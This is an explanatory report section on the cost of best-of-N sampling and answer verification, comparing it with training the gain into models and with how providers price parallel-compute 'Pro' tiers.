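Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes internal tests in which medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, and also made users' usage allowances last longer. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March, but users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. On 7 April Anthropic went back to high, called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff", and chose an even higher default for its newer Opus 4.7. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude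 Code, told Fortune (2026) that the company would test high effort for business customers "even if it comes at the cost of additional tokens and latency".

Only some users complained. Before reversing the change, Anthropic had added a startup notice and an on-screen selector so that anyone could easily return to high effort, but most people stayed on medium. They may have been content with it, or they may just have left the setting alone. From 26 March, a separate bug also made Claude lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. That must have caused part of the later discontent, but the first complaints came before the bug.

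Programmers have good reason to be more patient than someone asking ChatGPT for a recipe. Bad code can take an hour to find and fix, so another minute of thinking is worth it. Many coding jobs also run in the background, where nobody is waiting for the first token. If best-of-N spreads beyond expensive subscriptions, it is more likely to spread to this kind of work than to everyday chat, although the Claude Code episode also involved longer reasoning rather than best-of-N.

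### The price of a shorter wait

Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products can pay according to how soon they need the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's standard price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Batch and flex, two services for work that can wait, cost half as much, while fast mode costs twice the standard price.

A 500-token answer therefore costs 1.25 cents in batch, 2.5 cents at the standard rate and 5 cents in fast mode, excluding the prompt. A customer can buy four batch answers for the price of one fast answer from the same model. OpenAI's costs explain part of the difference, since faster service needs smaller batches, but OpenAI could not charge double the standard rate for fast mode unless some customers thought the time saved was worth the extra money.

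The list can also be used to estimate roughly what waiting costs in best-of-eight. Suppose fast mode doubles the speed from 50 to 100 tokens a second. The customer then pays an extra 2.5 cents to save five seconds, which is half a cent per second, or $18 an hour. At that rate, the 27-second wait in the exponential example costs about 14 cents, compared with 17.5 cents for the seven extra samples. With the narrower spread of lengths, the wait costs about 7 cents. For someone sitting at the screen, waiting could therefore add between 40% and 80% to the price of the extra samples. For a customer who can collect the results the next morning, the wait costs nothing and all eight samples cost 10 cents, twice the price of one fast answer.

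## What checking costs and when it pays

Eight overnight answers for ten cents are good value only if the system can identify the best one. Checking also takes compute, in some systems more than generating the answers, and most verifiers accept some wrong answers.

### Five kinds of verifier

A majority vote costs almost nothing beyond the samples themselves, but it fails when the model gets a question right only occasionally. In *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, Brown (2025) drew up to 10,000 answers to each of a range of mathematics and coding problems. On many of them, correct answers were rare, sometimes one in 10,000, so a majority vote would not have selected them.

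Software tests run the program a model wrote and compare its output with the expected result. They take hardly any GPU time, but somebody has to write them, and a faulty program passes if no test triggers the fault. Proof checkers are stricter because they check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so a wrong proof almost never passes. Someone still has to state the problem correctly in that language, which is impossible for most of what people ask a chat assistant. Brown's other examples of work with automatic checks are just as technical. They include translating code between languages, writing fast GPU routines and simulating chip designs.

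A reward model can score almost any answer, including the shopkeeper's letter, and it only has to read the text. On the fully loaded rack described earlier, reading an 8,000-token prompt and writing eight 1,000-token answers took 5 milliseconds of arithmetic per request. A reward model as large as the main model could read the prompt once and all eight answers in about 2 milliseconds, adding 40% to the arithmetic. One a tenth of the size would take about 0.2 milliseconds, adding 4%. However, even the top reward model in the benchmark described earlier often chose the wrong answer when the prompt gave precise instructions.

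A language model acting as judge can catch more mistakes if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but it has to generate that reasoning token by token, like any other answer. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) allowed their judges one to two times as many tokens as a solution. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) counted the tokens that a small open model, Qwen3-4B, used to check its own answers and repair any that failed. With prompts included, this second pass took 0.9 times as many tokens as the first attempt on competition mathematics, 1.1 times on common-sense questions and 1.5 times on school arithmetic. Writing out a check of every candidate therefore roughly doubles the tokens used per candidate.

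### When another sample is worth buying

Suppose for now that the verifier is perfect and that each sample is independently correct with probability p. Coverage after N samples is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, by the formula given earlier. One more sample helps only if the first N all failed and the new one is correct, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to coverage.

A provider should buy another sample as long as

p(1 − p)^N × V > c,

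where V is the value of a correct answer and c is the cost of generating and checking one more candidate. With p = 0.3, the added chance falls quickly:

| Samples so far | Coverage | Added by the next sample | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21 points | 4.8 times c |
| 4 | 76% | 7.2 points | 14 times c |
| 8 | 94% | 1.7 points | 58 times c |

If each candidate answer and its check together cost 5 cents, a second candidate is worth buying when a correct answer is worth more than 24 cents, and a ninth when a correct answer is worth more than $2.89.

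The table assumes that the provider chooses the number of samples in advance, as it must to generate all the candidates at once. If it can wait, it can draw one at a time and stop at the first success, which takes 3.3 samples on average. It then pays for a ninth sample only after eight failures, and that sample has the same 30% chance of success as the first. However, the user waits longer, and the provider rarely knows p, so eight failures in a row suggest that the question is harder than it looked.

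Average success rates can hide such questions. Suppose the model solves half of all requests 60% of the time and the other half never. Its average is still 30%, but coverage can't rise above 50%, and after four samples a fifth adds less than one percentage point. In Brown's measurements, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one sample each and 7.1% with 10,000. On average, each extra sample raised the chance of solving a problem by about seven in a million. For the 10,000 samples to break even, a solved problem would have to be worth about 140,000 times the cost of a sample.

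Repeated sampling was much better value in other cases. With automatic checks, repeated samples from Llama 8B beat a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a far stronger model, on every task Brown studied. Coverage often rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in samples, so the first few samples gave the most benefit per dollar.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is still right 30% of the time. Of 100 answers, 30 are right, and the verifier accepts 27 of them. It also accepts 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so 27 of the 34 accepted answers are right, or about 79%.

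Drawing more candidates makes the verifier more likely to accept something, but it doesn't change that figure. The verifier accepts an answer 34% of the time with one sample, and at least one answer 96% of the time with eight. If the provider delivers the first accepted answer of the eight, about 77% of users get a right answer, which is far better than 30%. But about 20% get a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, and drawing more samples doesn't help them.

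Harder questions make this worse, because more of the candidates are wrong. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the same verifier accepts 9 right answers and 9 wrong ones out of 100, so half of the answers it accepts are wrong. *Inference Scaling fLaws*, a 2024 paper by Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that extra samples from a weak model can't make up for a verifier that accepts wrong answers.

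Brown ran into the selection problem in software engineering. His system had to fix reported faults in real Python projects, and the benchmark judged each fix with tests hidden from the model. The system generated ten candidate fixes, revising each one after running it, and had the model write its own tests. It kept the candidates that passed the most of these tests, then had a model choose among them. This recovered just over half of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection, and the rest of the gap remained because the system often failed to identify a correct fix among its candidates.

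### Spending on answers or on judges

A provider with a fixed budget can spend all of it on generating answers and take a vote among them, or generate fewer answers and have a judge check each one. Singhi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 128 competition mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B as both solver and judge. They trained the judge on checks written by GPT-4o. The judge wrote up to 32 separate checks of each solution, and the system returned the solution with the best average verdict.

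If one counts only solutions, the judge looks efficient, since with 32 checks of each solution it matched the vote using a quarter as many. But the checks take far more tokens than the solutions. If one check costs λ times as much as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

S(1 + λV)

solutions' worth of compute. With λ = 2, eight solutions and 32 checks of each cost as much as 520 solutions. Counted this way, the judge needed eight times as much compute as the vote to reach the same accuracy. The vote stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and with a large enough budget the judge overtook it. Its eventual lead of 3.8% took 128 times as much compute, and on 128 problems that is a difference of about five at most.

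The judge helped most on the hardest problems, where using it solved up to 30% more than voting did, presumably because the most common answer to those problems is often wrong. Singhi and colleagues also found that, with a judge, the best way to use a growing budget was to increase both solutions and checks, but to increase solutions faster.

The general result held for a 70-billion-weight Llama model and for a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. All of these models are weak by current standards, and a better judge would need fewer checks. The comparison also doesn't apply to open-ended writing such as the shopkeeper's letter.

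### Asking for a second opinion

Repeating a check helps only if the repeats make different errors. Five independent judges that are each wrong 35% of the time reach a wrong majority about 24% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong as often as one judge.

In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both cases by corrupting known verdicts at chosen rates. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. At a 35% error rate, a vote of five independent verdicts raised balanced accuracy from 66% to 77%. The gain shrank as the verdicts shared more of their errors, and reached zero when they shared all of them. At a 65% error rate, voting lowered balanced accuracy by 12 points.

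The evidence is largely synthetic, but it also includes tests of real verifiers. Five checks with mostly separate errors reached 80%, while five with a common source of error reached 72%. Both cost nearly five times as much as one check. Errors overlapped by 78% across repeated calls to one model, compared with 32% across models from different families, and a check by a model from another family added about seven times as much as a repeat. Providers who want a second check should therefore use a model from another family.

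Checks can also differ greatly in price. For the shopkeeper, code can count the words in each letter for nothing, while judging a letter's tone might cost as much as generating another letter. If two of the four letters are too long, running the word count first halves the number that need a tone check. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into an algorithm for candidates that must pass several noisy checks. It estimates the cost of approving each candidate and concentrates on the cheapest. Borderline candidates cost more because the number of calls needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between a candidate's average score and the pass mark, so halving the gap quadruples the calls.

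The researchers prove that, for large enough budgets, their method approves about as many good candidates as any method could. But they define "good" by each verifier's average score. If the tone judge consistently scores curt letters too high, more calls will only measure that inflated average more precisely.

### Checking only the doubtful answers

A second pass can also make a correct answer wrong. Dip and colleagues counted how often this happened when Qwen3-4B checked its own work. They gave the model 4,096 tokens for a first attempt and up to 4,096 more for a check. In the check, the model had to test its answer in at least two ways, such as substituting it back into the equation, and change the answer if a test failed. Their controller, SEVRA, used the first attempt to predict whether a check was likely to repair the answer. They compared SEVRA with checking every answer and with giving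 the model 8,192 tokens for one unchecked attempt.

| Questions | Method | Correct | Tokens per question | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | One attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | none |
| | Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| | Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| | One longer attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | none |
| Common sense | One attempt | 76.5% | 2,234 | none |
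| | Check every answer | 72.3% | 4,794 | 5.9% |
| | Vote among five | 78.4% | 11,343 | 1.6% |

In competition mathematics, many first attempts failed because the model ran out of tokens. A check gave it room to finish, and so did a higher token limit. Compared with one short attempt, the higher limit used about 4,800 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, while selective checking used about 16,000.

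The same pattern appeared in school arithmetic, where the model was already right 93.4% of the time. Checking every answer left accuracy unchanged, because it made as many right answers wrong as it corrected. SEVRA checked 3% of the answers and raised accuracy to 94.5%, but a higher length limit on first attempts did equally well with fewer tokens. Of 1,319 first attempts, 38 had hit the length limit, and checking raised accuracy on those from 16% to 53%. Checking the attempts that had finished normally lowered their accuracy by about a percentage point.

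Providers can detect an unfinished attempt without a second model. A simple formula came within half a point of the best trained controller by using signs such as length and whether the model finished. Dip and colleagues advise setting the initial token limit first and adding selective checks only where a business needs a record of them or wants to limit the damage from changed answers.

On the common-sense questions, checking every answer did more harm than good. Voting among five samples helped, but it used about 480,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, enough to generate 215 ordinary answers. At least one of the samples was right 85% of the time, so a better verifier would usually have had a correct answer to choose.

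These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might change fewer correct answers to wrong ones. They still show that tests of extra checking should include a longer first attempt for comparison, because checking would have looked very worthwhile if compared only with the short attempt.

### Ten short attempts or one long one

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested larger models under the same kind of rule. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five sets of difficult tasks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, could submit an answer, keep working and submit again. The researchers ran one version of the experiment in which they told the model after each submission whether it was right, and another in which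 they gave no feedback.

That small amount of feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Further submissions raised the success rate there by 25 points with feedback and by 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three sets, the researchers found no significant effect of feedback on overall success.

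Even the gains without feedback overstate what a user would get, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right, while a user needs the system to settle on one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the sets. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

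McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether a fixed number of tokens works better in one long attempt or split across ten shorter ones, again giving credit if any attempt succeeded. Ten attempts beat one by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was only 6 points on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and 3 on both SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

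Programs check the answers on the three sets with small gains. On the two with large gains, a language model graded them against reference answers or a marking scheme designed by doctors, neither of which a live service has. In this experiment, separate attempts helped most where a provider would find it hardest to choose among them. A small pilot suggested that a model acting as judge could recover much of the lost score on some sets, so the gap may narrow.

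Separate attempts also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though that set had only 12 problems. A model that can make good use of a long attempt loses some of that benefit when the provider splits its budget across ten attempts.

### What a successful bug fix costs

In November 2026, VentureBeat measured how much AI models cost per successful fix in a coding test. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that the technology site introduced five kinds of fault into its own program for processing survey responses, which is about 8,400 lines long. It gave each of four models three attempts at each fault, with up to 70 tool calls (steps such as reading or editing a file) per attempt. The cost per fix includes the money spent on failed attempts.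 The last column adds an assumed $5 per attempt for a programmer's time checking it.

| Model | Successful attempts | Total cost | Cost per fix | Cost per fix with $5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 of 15 | $89 | $8.90 | $16.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 15 | $29 | $3.22 | $11.56 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 of 15 | $10 | $2.00 | $17.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 of 15 | $1 | $0.25 | $19.00 |

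If checking is free, DeepSeek is by far the cheapest. At $5 per check it becomes the most expensive, because it needs nearly four attempts per success and the programmer has to check them all. Drawing extra samples from a cheap model therefore makes sense only if the checks are cheap too.

DeepSeek's failures might need less than $5 worth of attention, because most were attempts that ran out of steps, which a program can detect. Opus and Fable more often produced a finished but wrong fix, which can only be detected by checking the fix itself.

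Each model made only 15 attempts, on five faults in one program, so Fable's lead of one success over Opus doesn't show that it is better. When VentureBeat raised the limit to 100 tool calls, Opus also reached ten successes, for about $33.

The averages also hide large differences between faults. DeepSeek fixed the easiest fault in all three attempts, but succeeded in only one of 12 attempts at the other four. All four models failed every attempt at the hardest fault, in which two errors masked each other. The program counted the wrong survey respondents, but their number matched the published total, so a test that compared only the totals would have passed the program without any repair.

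Larger coding comparisons, which use different tasks, also show that the price of success varies widely. Ruby on Rails (2026), the web framework's own site, reports 63 runs per model. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each solved 58. Fable 5.1 cost $75 in total, or $1.29 per solved run, and Opus 5 cost $120, or $2.07 per solved run. Kotlin (2026), the programming language's site, lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as solving 67.7% of its tasks at an average of 8 cents, and Opus 5.5 as solving 75.3% at 84 cents.

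With a free and reliable test, a customer could try DeepSeek on every Kotlin task and call Opus only when DeepSeek fails. This would solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone and cost about 35 cents per task, assuming the tasks DeepSeek fails are no more expensive than average to run on Opus. The saving depends on the test, because without it the customer would not know when to call Opus.

### Why chat rarely passes the test

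Suppose a chat model gives a satisfactory reply 80% of the time. A second reply helps only when the first is poor, so even with a perfect judge it raises that rate by 16 percentage points, to 96%. If the judge compares the two replies and writes about as much as one of them, the provider pays for the equivalent of two extra replies. At the standard GPT-6 Astra price quoted earlier, two 500-token replies cost 5 cents, so a satisfactory reply would have to be worth more than 31 cents to justify the expense.

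Judges of tone and helpfulness are far from perfect. The two replies differ in quality 32% of the time, and a judge that picks the better one in 60% of those cases raises the share of satisfactory replies by only 3.2 percentage points. For checking to pay, one more satisfactory reply would then have to be worth more than $1.56. Providers' own costs are lower than their list prices, but the ratio is the same, so one more satisfactory reply still has to be worth over 60 times what a reply costs them to produce.

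Few chat replies are worth that much to a provider. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 600 messages brings in about 3 cents a message, whether or not each reply is the best of several. Better replies may keep some subscribers from leaving, but a gain of three percentage points is hard to notice.

Chat users also check replies themselves. They read the reply anyway, know what they wanted, and can ask for another if it falls short. The provider then generates a second reply only for the 20% who need one, and pays nothing for a judge. Those users lose some time, but this costs much less in total than generating and comparing two replies for everyone.

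Some chat questions have high stakes, such as whether two medicines are safe together. A right answer to such a question is easily worth a few dollars, but the provider has no cheap and reliable way to recognise it, and often users can't either. The 28-point gain on HealthBench suggests that a good medical verifier would be worth a lot.

Providers can also use plain code to check whether an answer meets parts of an ordinary request. If the shopkeeper's letter runs over 100 words, the system can detect that for free and write another, which easily passes the buying rule. But it would write another only after a failure, so most customers would still get the model's first letter.

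## Training the gain into the model instead of paying for it on every request

Best-of-N is rarely worth its cost for everyday chat, but a developer can train a model to give answers like the ones it would have picked. During training, the developer generates many answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that the model tends to produce a high-scoring answer on its first try. The developer pays for the extra answers once, and every later user gets a single sample from the improved model.

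### Best-of-N distillation

The Llama 2 team did a simple version of this when it trained the model on its own highest-scoring answers. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out exactly what such training should aim for. Suppose a fraction q of the model's possible answers to a prompt score no higher than answer y. If the model rarely writes the same answer twice, best-of-N delivers y with probability

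P_N(y) = N × P(y) × q^(N−1),

where P(y) is the model's ordinary probability of writing y. Any of the N candidates could be y, and the other N − 1 must all score no higher. With four candidates, a letter that outscores 95% of the shopkeeper's possible letters becomes 3.4 times as likely as before. A middling letter becomes half as likely, and one that outscores only 10% becomes 250 times less likely.

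Distillation trains the model to produce answers with these new probabilities, so that one draw resembles the best of several. In the practical version, the developer keeps a reference copy of the model. For each training prompt, the copy generates two answers, the model being trained generates one, and a reward model scores all three. The update makes the better of the copy's two answers more likely. If the trained model's own answer scored below both, the update also makes that answer less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the copy. The copy's weights then move slightly towards the model's, and the process repeats with new prompts.

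Two answers at a time are enough because the reference copy keeps improving. The best of two answers from a model that already writes best-of-two answers is equivalent to the best of four from the original. Ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024, though Sessa and colleagues warn that raising the equivalent number of answers too far eventually exploits faults in the reward model.

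On a summarisation task with N set at eight, they also found that training the model only to imitate the winning answers raised its scores less than combining imitation with penalties for its own weak answers. Google used the method to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

For mathematics and code, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program replaces the reward model. The program scores an answer 1 if the result is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

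A common method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

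### How much one trained answer recovers

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for a rough estimate. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 competition problems with six reinforcement learning methods. They compared one answer from each trained model with 256 answers from the original model, counting a problem as solved if any of the 256 was right. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the share of the possible improvement that one answer from the trained model achieved.

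| Test problems | Original, one answer | Trained, one answer | Original, any of 256 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (harder) | 10.2% | 23.8–28.1% | 69.1% | 23–30% |
| MATH500 (easier) | 34.5% | 73.5–75.6% | 96.2% | 63–67% |

This comparison is very demanding, because no provider would draw 256 samples for an ordinary request, and none has a perfect verifier for most such requests. The trained models do much better against smaller numbers of samples. If all MATH500 problems were equally hard, three answers from the original model would include a correct one 72% of the time. Differences in difficulty can only lower that figure, so one trained answer beats a perfect choice among three original ones on MATH500. By the same reasoning, it beats a perfect choice between two on Omni-MATH. The number of original answers that one trained answer matches is probably higher on both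 benchmarks.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Yue and colleagues gave the original model no worked examples, and they note that without them it often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Longer training also helped less than it seemed to. Between steps 150 and 450 of one run, accuracy rose from 26% to 43% on the training problems but only from 25% to 28% on the Omni-MATH test.

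Another experiment recovered far more of the gain. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes an ensemble that combines the 50 best of 5,000 variants of a small model, so each answer requires running 50 models. On school mathematics, the original model scored 58.8% and the ensemble 76.4%. The researchers then trained the original model on reasoning and answers to hard questions, and it scored 74.9% by itself, keeping about 91% of the ensemble's gain. This training took about 2% as much compute as building the ensemble. However, the test problems were easy and the ensemble used 50 different sets of weights, so the gain from best-of-N sampling with a single model may be harder to train in.

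There is less evidence for open-ended writing. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared trained models with best-of-N on a set of helpfulness conversations, when both had moved equally far from the original model's probabilities. GRPO and the paper's own method both narrowed the gap with best-of-N, which is close to the theoretical optimum on this measure.

### The daily bill

Suppose a sample costs $0.002 and a provider answers a billion requests a day. Best-of-eight needs seven extra samples per request, so it adds

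7 × $0.002 × 1,000,000,000 = $14 million a day,

or about $5.1 billion a year, before any scoring. If the provider's chips can write eight candidates for 3.3 times the cost of one, as on the full rack described earlier, the extra cost is still $4.6 million a day.

Suppose the developer trains on a billion scored answers instead. Generating them costs $2 million at the same price. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so the updates add roughly $6 million, for a total of $8 million. The provider would spend that much on best-of-eight in about 14 hours. A billion answers is also a high estimate. The longest run that Yue and colleagues report would have used about 460,000, assuming one batch of 128 problems and eight answers per problem at each step.

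Staff, scoring and failed experiments would add to the cost of training, and the developer has to pay again for each new model. But even if the total were fifty times higher, spending on best-of-eight would exceed it within a month. Training is therefore still much better value for a mass-market service, even if the trained model recovers only part of the gain.

Suppose an engineering firm has 1,000 difficult programming tasks a day, each with reliable automatic tests, and an attempt costs $2. Making seven extra attempts at every task would cost $14,000 a day. Training on a million attempts, with updates again costing three times as much as the attempts themselves, would again cost $8 million. That money would pay for best-of-eight for 571 days, and by then the firm would probably have switched to a newer model. If the firm had only ten such tasks a day, the money would last more than 150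 years.

The extra attempts are worth the additional $14 per task to such a firm if it values a solution at more than about $22, assuming the 30% success rate used earlier. The firm also benefits from whatever general programming training the provider has already paid for, and can add its own sampling to that.

### Equal spending on training and inference

The more requests a model answers, the more training compute a developer can justify using to reduce the compute each request needs. In *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (Epoch AI, 2024), Erdil applied this reasoning to the whole compute budget and argued that developers should split it roughly equally between training and inference.

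His starting point is that a developer can often get the same quality with ten times the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute, or the reverse. A company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could then switch to 10 and 10, and cut its total from 101 to 20. More generally, suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the developer divide inference compute by 10^α. At the cheapest split between training compute T and inference compute I, a small shift either way costs as much as it saves, which requires

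βT = αI.

Training's share of total compute should then be α / (α + β). If ten times the training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, two thirds of the total should go to training. Spending on training and inference would differ tenfold only if α and β also differed tenfold, and Erdil found no evidence of that.

He took his exchange rates from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson. They estimated that, with repeated sampling, a millionfold increase in inference could replace at most a thousandfold increase in training when answers are easy to verify. When answers are hard to verify, the range was much smaller, with about 28 times the inference replacing ten times the training. If these average rates held throughout, the formula would give inference 33% of the total when verification is easy and 41% when it is hard.

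The argument for parity between training and inference assumes that developers can forecast demand and can still trade more training for cheaper inference at their current level of spending. Erdil says inference could dominate if developers run out of ways to make it cheaper. Providers that serve single samples have already exhausted one of those ways, since they can't generate fewer than one answer. They can still train smaller models or shorten the models' reasoning, so the argument doesn't depend on sampling.

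The figures available when Erdil wrote fit the argument well. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training takes three times as much compute per token as generation, so training a large model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating about 30 trillion.

Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, gives a more detailed comparison. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, nearly four times the bill for the same period in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of this, down from 44%. The outlet estimates that free access cost up to $640 million more, and that training,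 research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion.

That is about two dollars on training, research and internal use for every dollar on serving users. The ratio fits Erdil's looser claim that neither kind of spending should be ten times the other, but the split became less equal over the year. The test is imperfect because internal use of Claude is inference, and research pays for experiments and future models, whereas Erdil's formula covers the training of a model that users will run. Anthropic also says it had too little compute to meet customer demand. With enough, it might have spent a larger share on serving.

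### When training makes sampling more useful

So far training has been a substitute for sampling, but it can also make extra samples more valuable. With a perfect verifier, a second sample adds 21 percentage points when each sample succeeds 30% of the time, as shown earlier, but only about 5 points when the success rate is 5% or 95%. Training that raises the success rate from 5% to 30% therefore gives a provider more reason to sample, but raising it further to 95% leaves little reason.

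Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, the trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had a few samples per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. In the longest training run, the share of Omni-MATH test problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

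Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found the losses mainly on problems that the original model rarely solved. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight sampled answers contains a right one in only about 8% of cases, so training seldom reinforces one. Zhou kept the model close to its original probabilities on such problems and trained normally on the rest, which improved both single-answer accuracy and coverage compared with ordinary GRPO.

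Other researchers found no such loss. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a trained 7-billion-weight model stayed about 10% ahead of its starting model on programming problems, from one sample up to 1,024. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model that writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, it solved 88.2% of problems within eight samples, while its starting model solved 85.7% within 256. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that once strategies specialise, any update that improves single answers must lower the success rate on some prompt. This can be true alongside the results of the other two papers, because a model can still solve a problem with enough samples after its success rate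 on that problem falls.

A developer who expects to sample several answers at deployment can train the model for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the average answer, but *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards the best answer in a set, which keeps the model's answers more varied. For writing, Balashankar and colleagues used a similar method that scores each answer with a reward model, finds the fraction u of 100 answers from the original model that it beats, and trains on a reward of e^(10u). An answer that beats 90% of the others earns about 55 times the reward of one that beats half. Best-of-N will discard most weak answers anyway, so the training concentrates on making excellent ones more common.

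With best-of-four, this training method's win rates against the original model were up to 3% higher on helpfulness and 8% higher on summaries than those of the best rival method. A larger model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched human preferences only about 77% of the time. The same researchers also trained a model to resist users who retry a harmful request until one answer gets through. They did this by rewarding improvements in the worst answers, and win rates for the worst of several samples rose by up to 5%.

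A provider that plans to draw many samples per request could be better off training a smaller model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed the compute available per request, so that a 7-billion-weight model could draw ten samples with the compute a 70-billion-weight model uses for one. They fitted formulas to 106 small models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight. All the models had fewer than a billion weights and answered simple questions. The formulas also treat a question as solved if any sample is right, so a provider with an unreliable verifier would get less from the smaller model's extra samples.

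## Where users already pay for several samples

Training hasn't ended the demand for extra computation on hard questions. OpenAI, Google and xAI have each sold an expensive subscription whose top model works on several answers in parallel before it responds. None of them publishes how many answers the model writes, so customers don't know how much extra computation they are paying for.

### GPT-5 Pro

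OpenAI launched GPT-5 Pro with the rest of the GPT-5 family in August 2025. The *GPT-5 system card* describes it as the ordinary reasoning model run with "a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute". Pro customers therefore get the same weights as other users of the reasoning model, and pay for a different way of running them. The *GPT-5.5 system card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro the same way.

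That wording fits best-of-N, but it also fits a vote, or a system in which the model reads several drafts and combines them into a new answer. Some outside developers assume that OpenAI draws several answers and has a model pick one, but that is an inference. The difference matters to users because only best-of-N uses a score to choose which answer they receive.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that outside experts compared GPT-5 Pro with the ordinary reasoning model on more than 1,000 work-related prompts. They preferred Pro 67.8% of the time, and Pro made 22% fewer major errors. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the experts still didn't prefer Pro in about a third of comparisons. OpenAI also credits Pro with thinking for longer, so some of the gain could come from sequential reasoning rather than from taking several samples.

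Developers could first buy GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 pro* lists it at $15 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5*, recorded GPT-5 at $1.25 and $10, a twelfth as much. The table adds prices from OpenAI's *o3-pro*, *GPT-5.4 Pro* and *GPT-5.5 Pro*. Its prices for the ordinary GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Pro model | Pro price (input / output) | Ordinary model | Multiple |
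|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | $20 / $80 | $2 / $8 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $15 / $120 | $1.25 / $10 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | $30 / $180 | $2.50 / $15 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $30 / $180 | $5 / $30 | 6 |

The ratio of Pro's price to the ordinary model's does not measure how many answers Pro samples. It fell from 12 to 6 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because OpenAI doubled the ordinary model's price and left Pro's unchanged, which is no reason to think Pro began writing half as many answers. OpenAI also charged twelve times as much for input to GPT-5 Pro as for input to GPT-5, even though candidates can share one reading of the prompt, as shown earlier. The higher price may also cover longer reasoning, smaller batches, the work of choosing an answer and a bigger profit margin.

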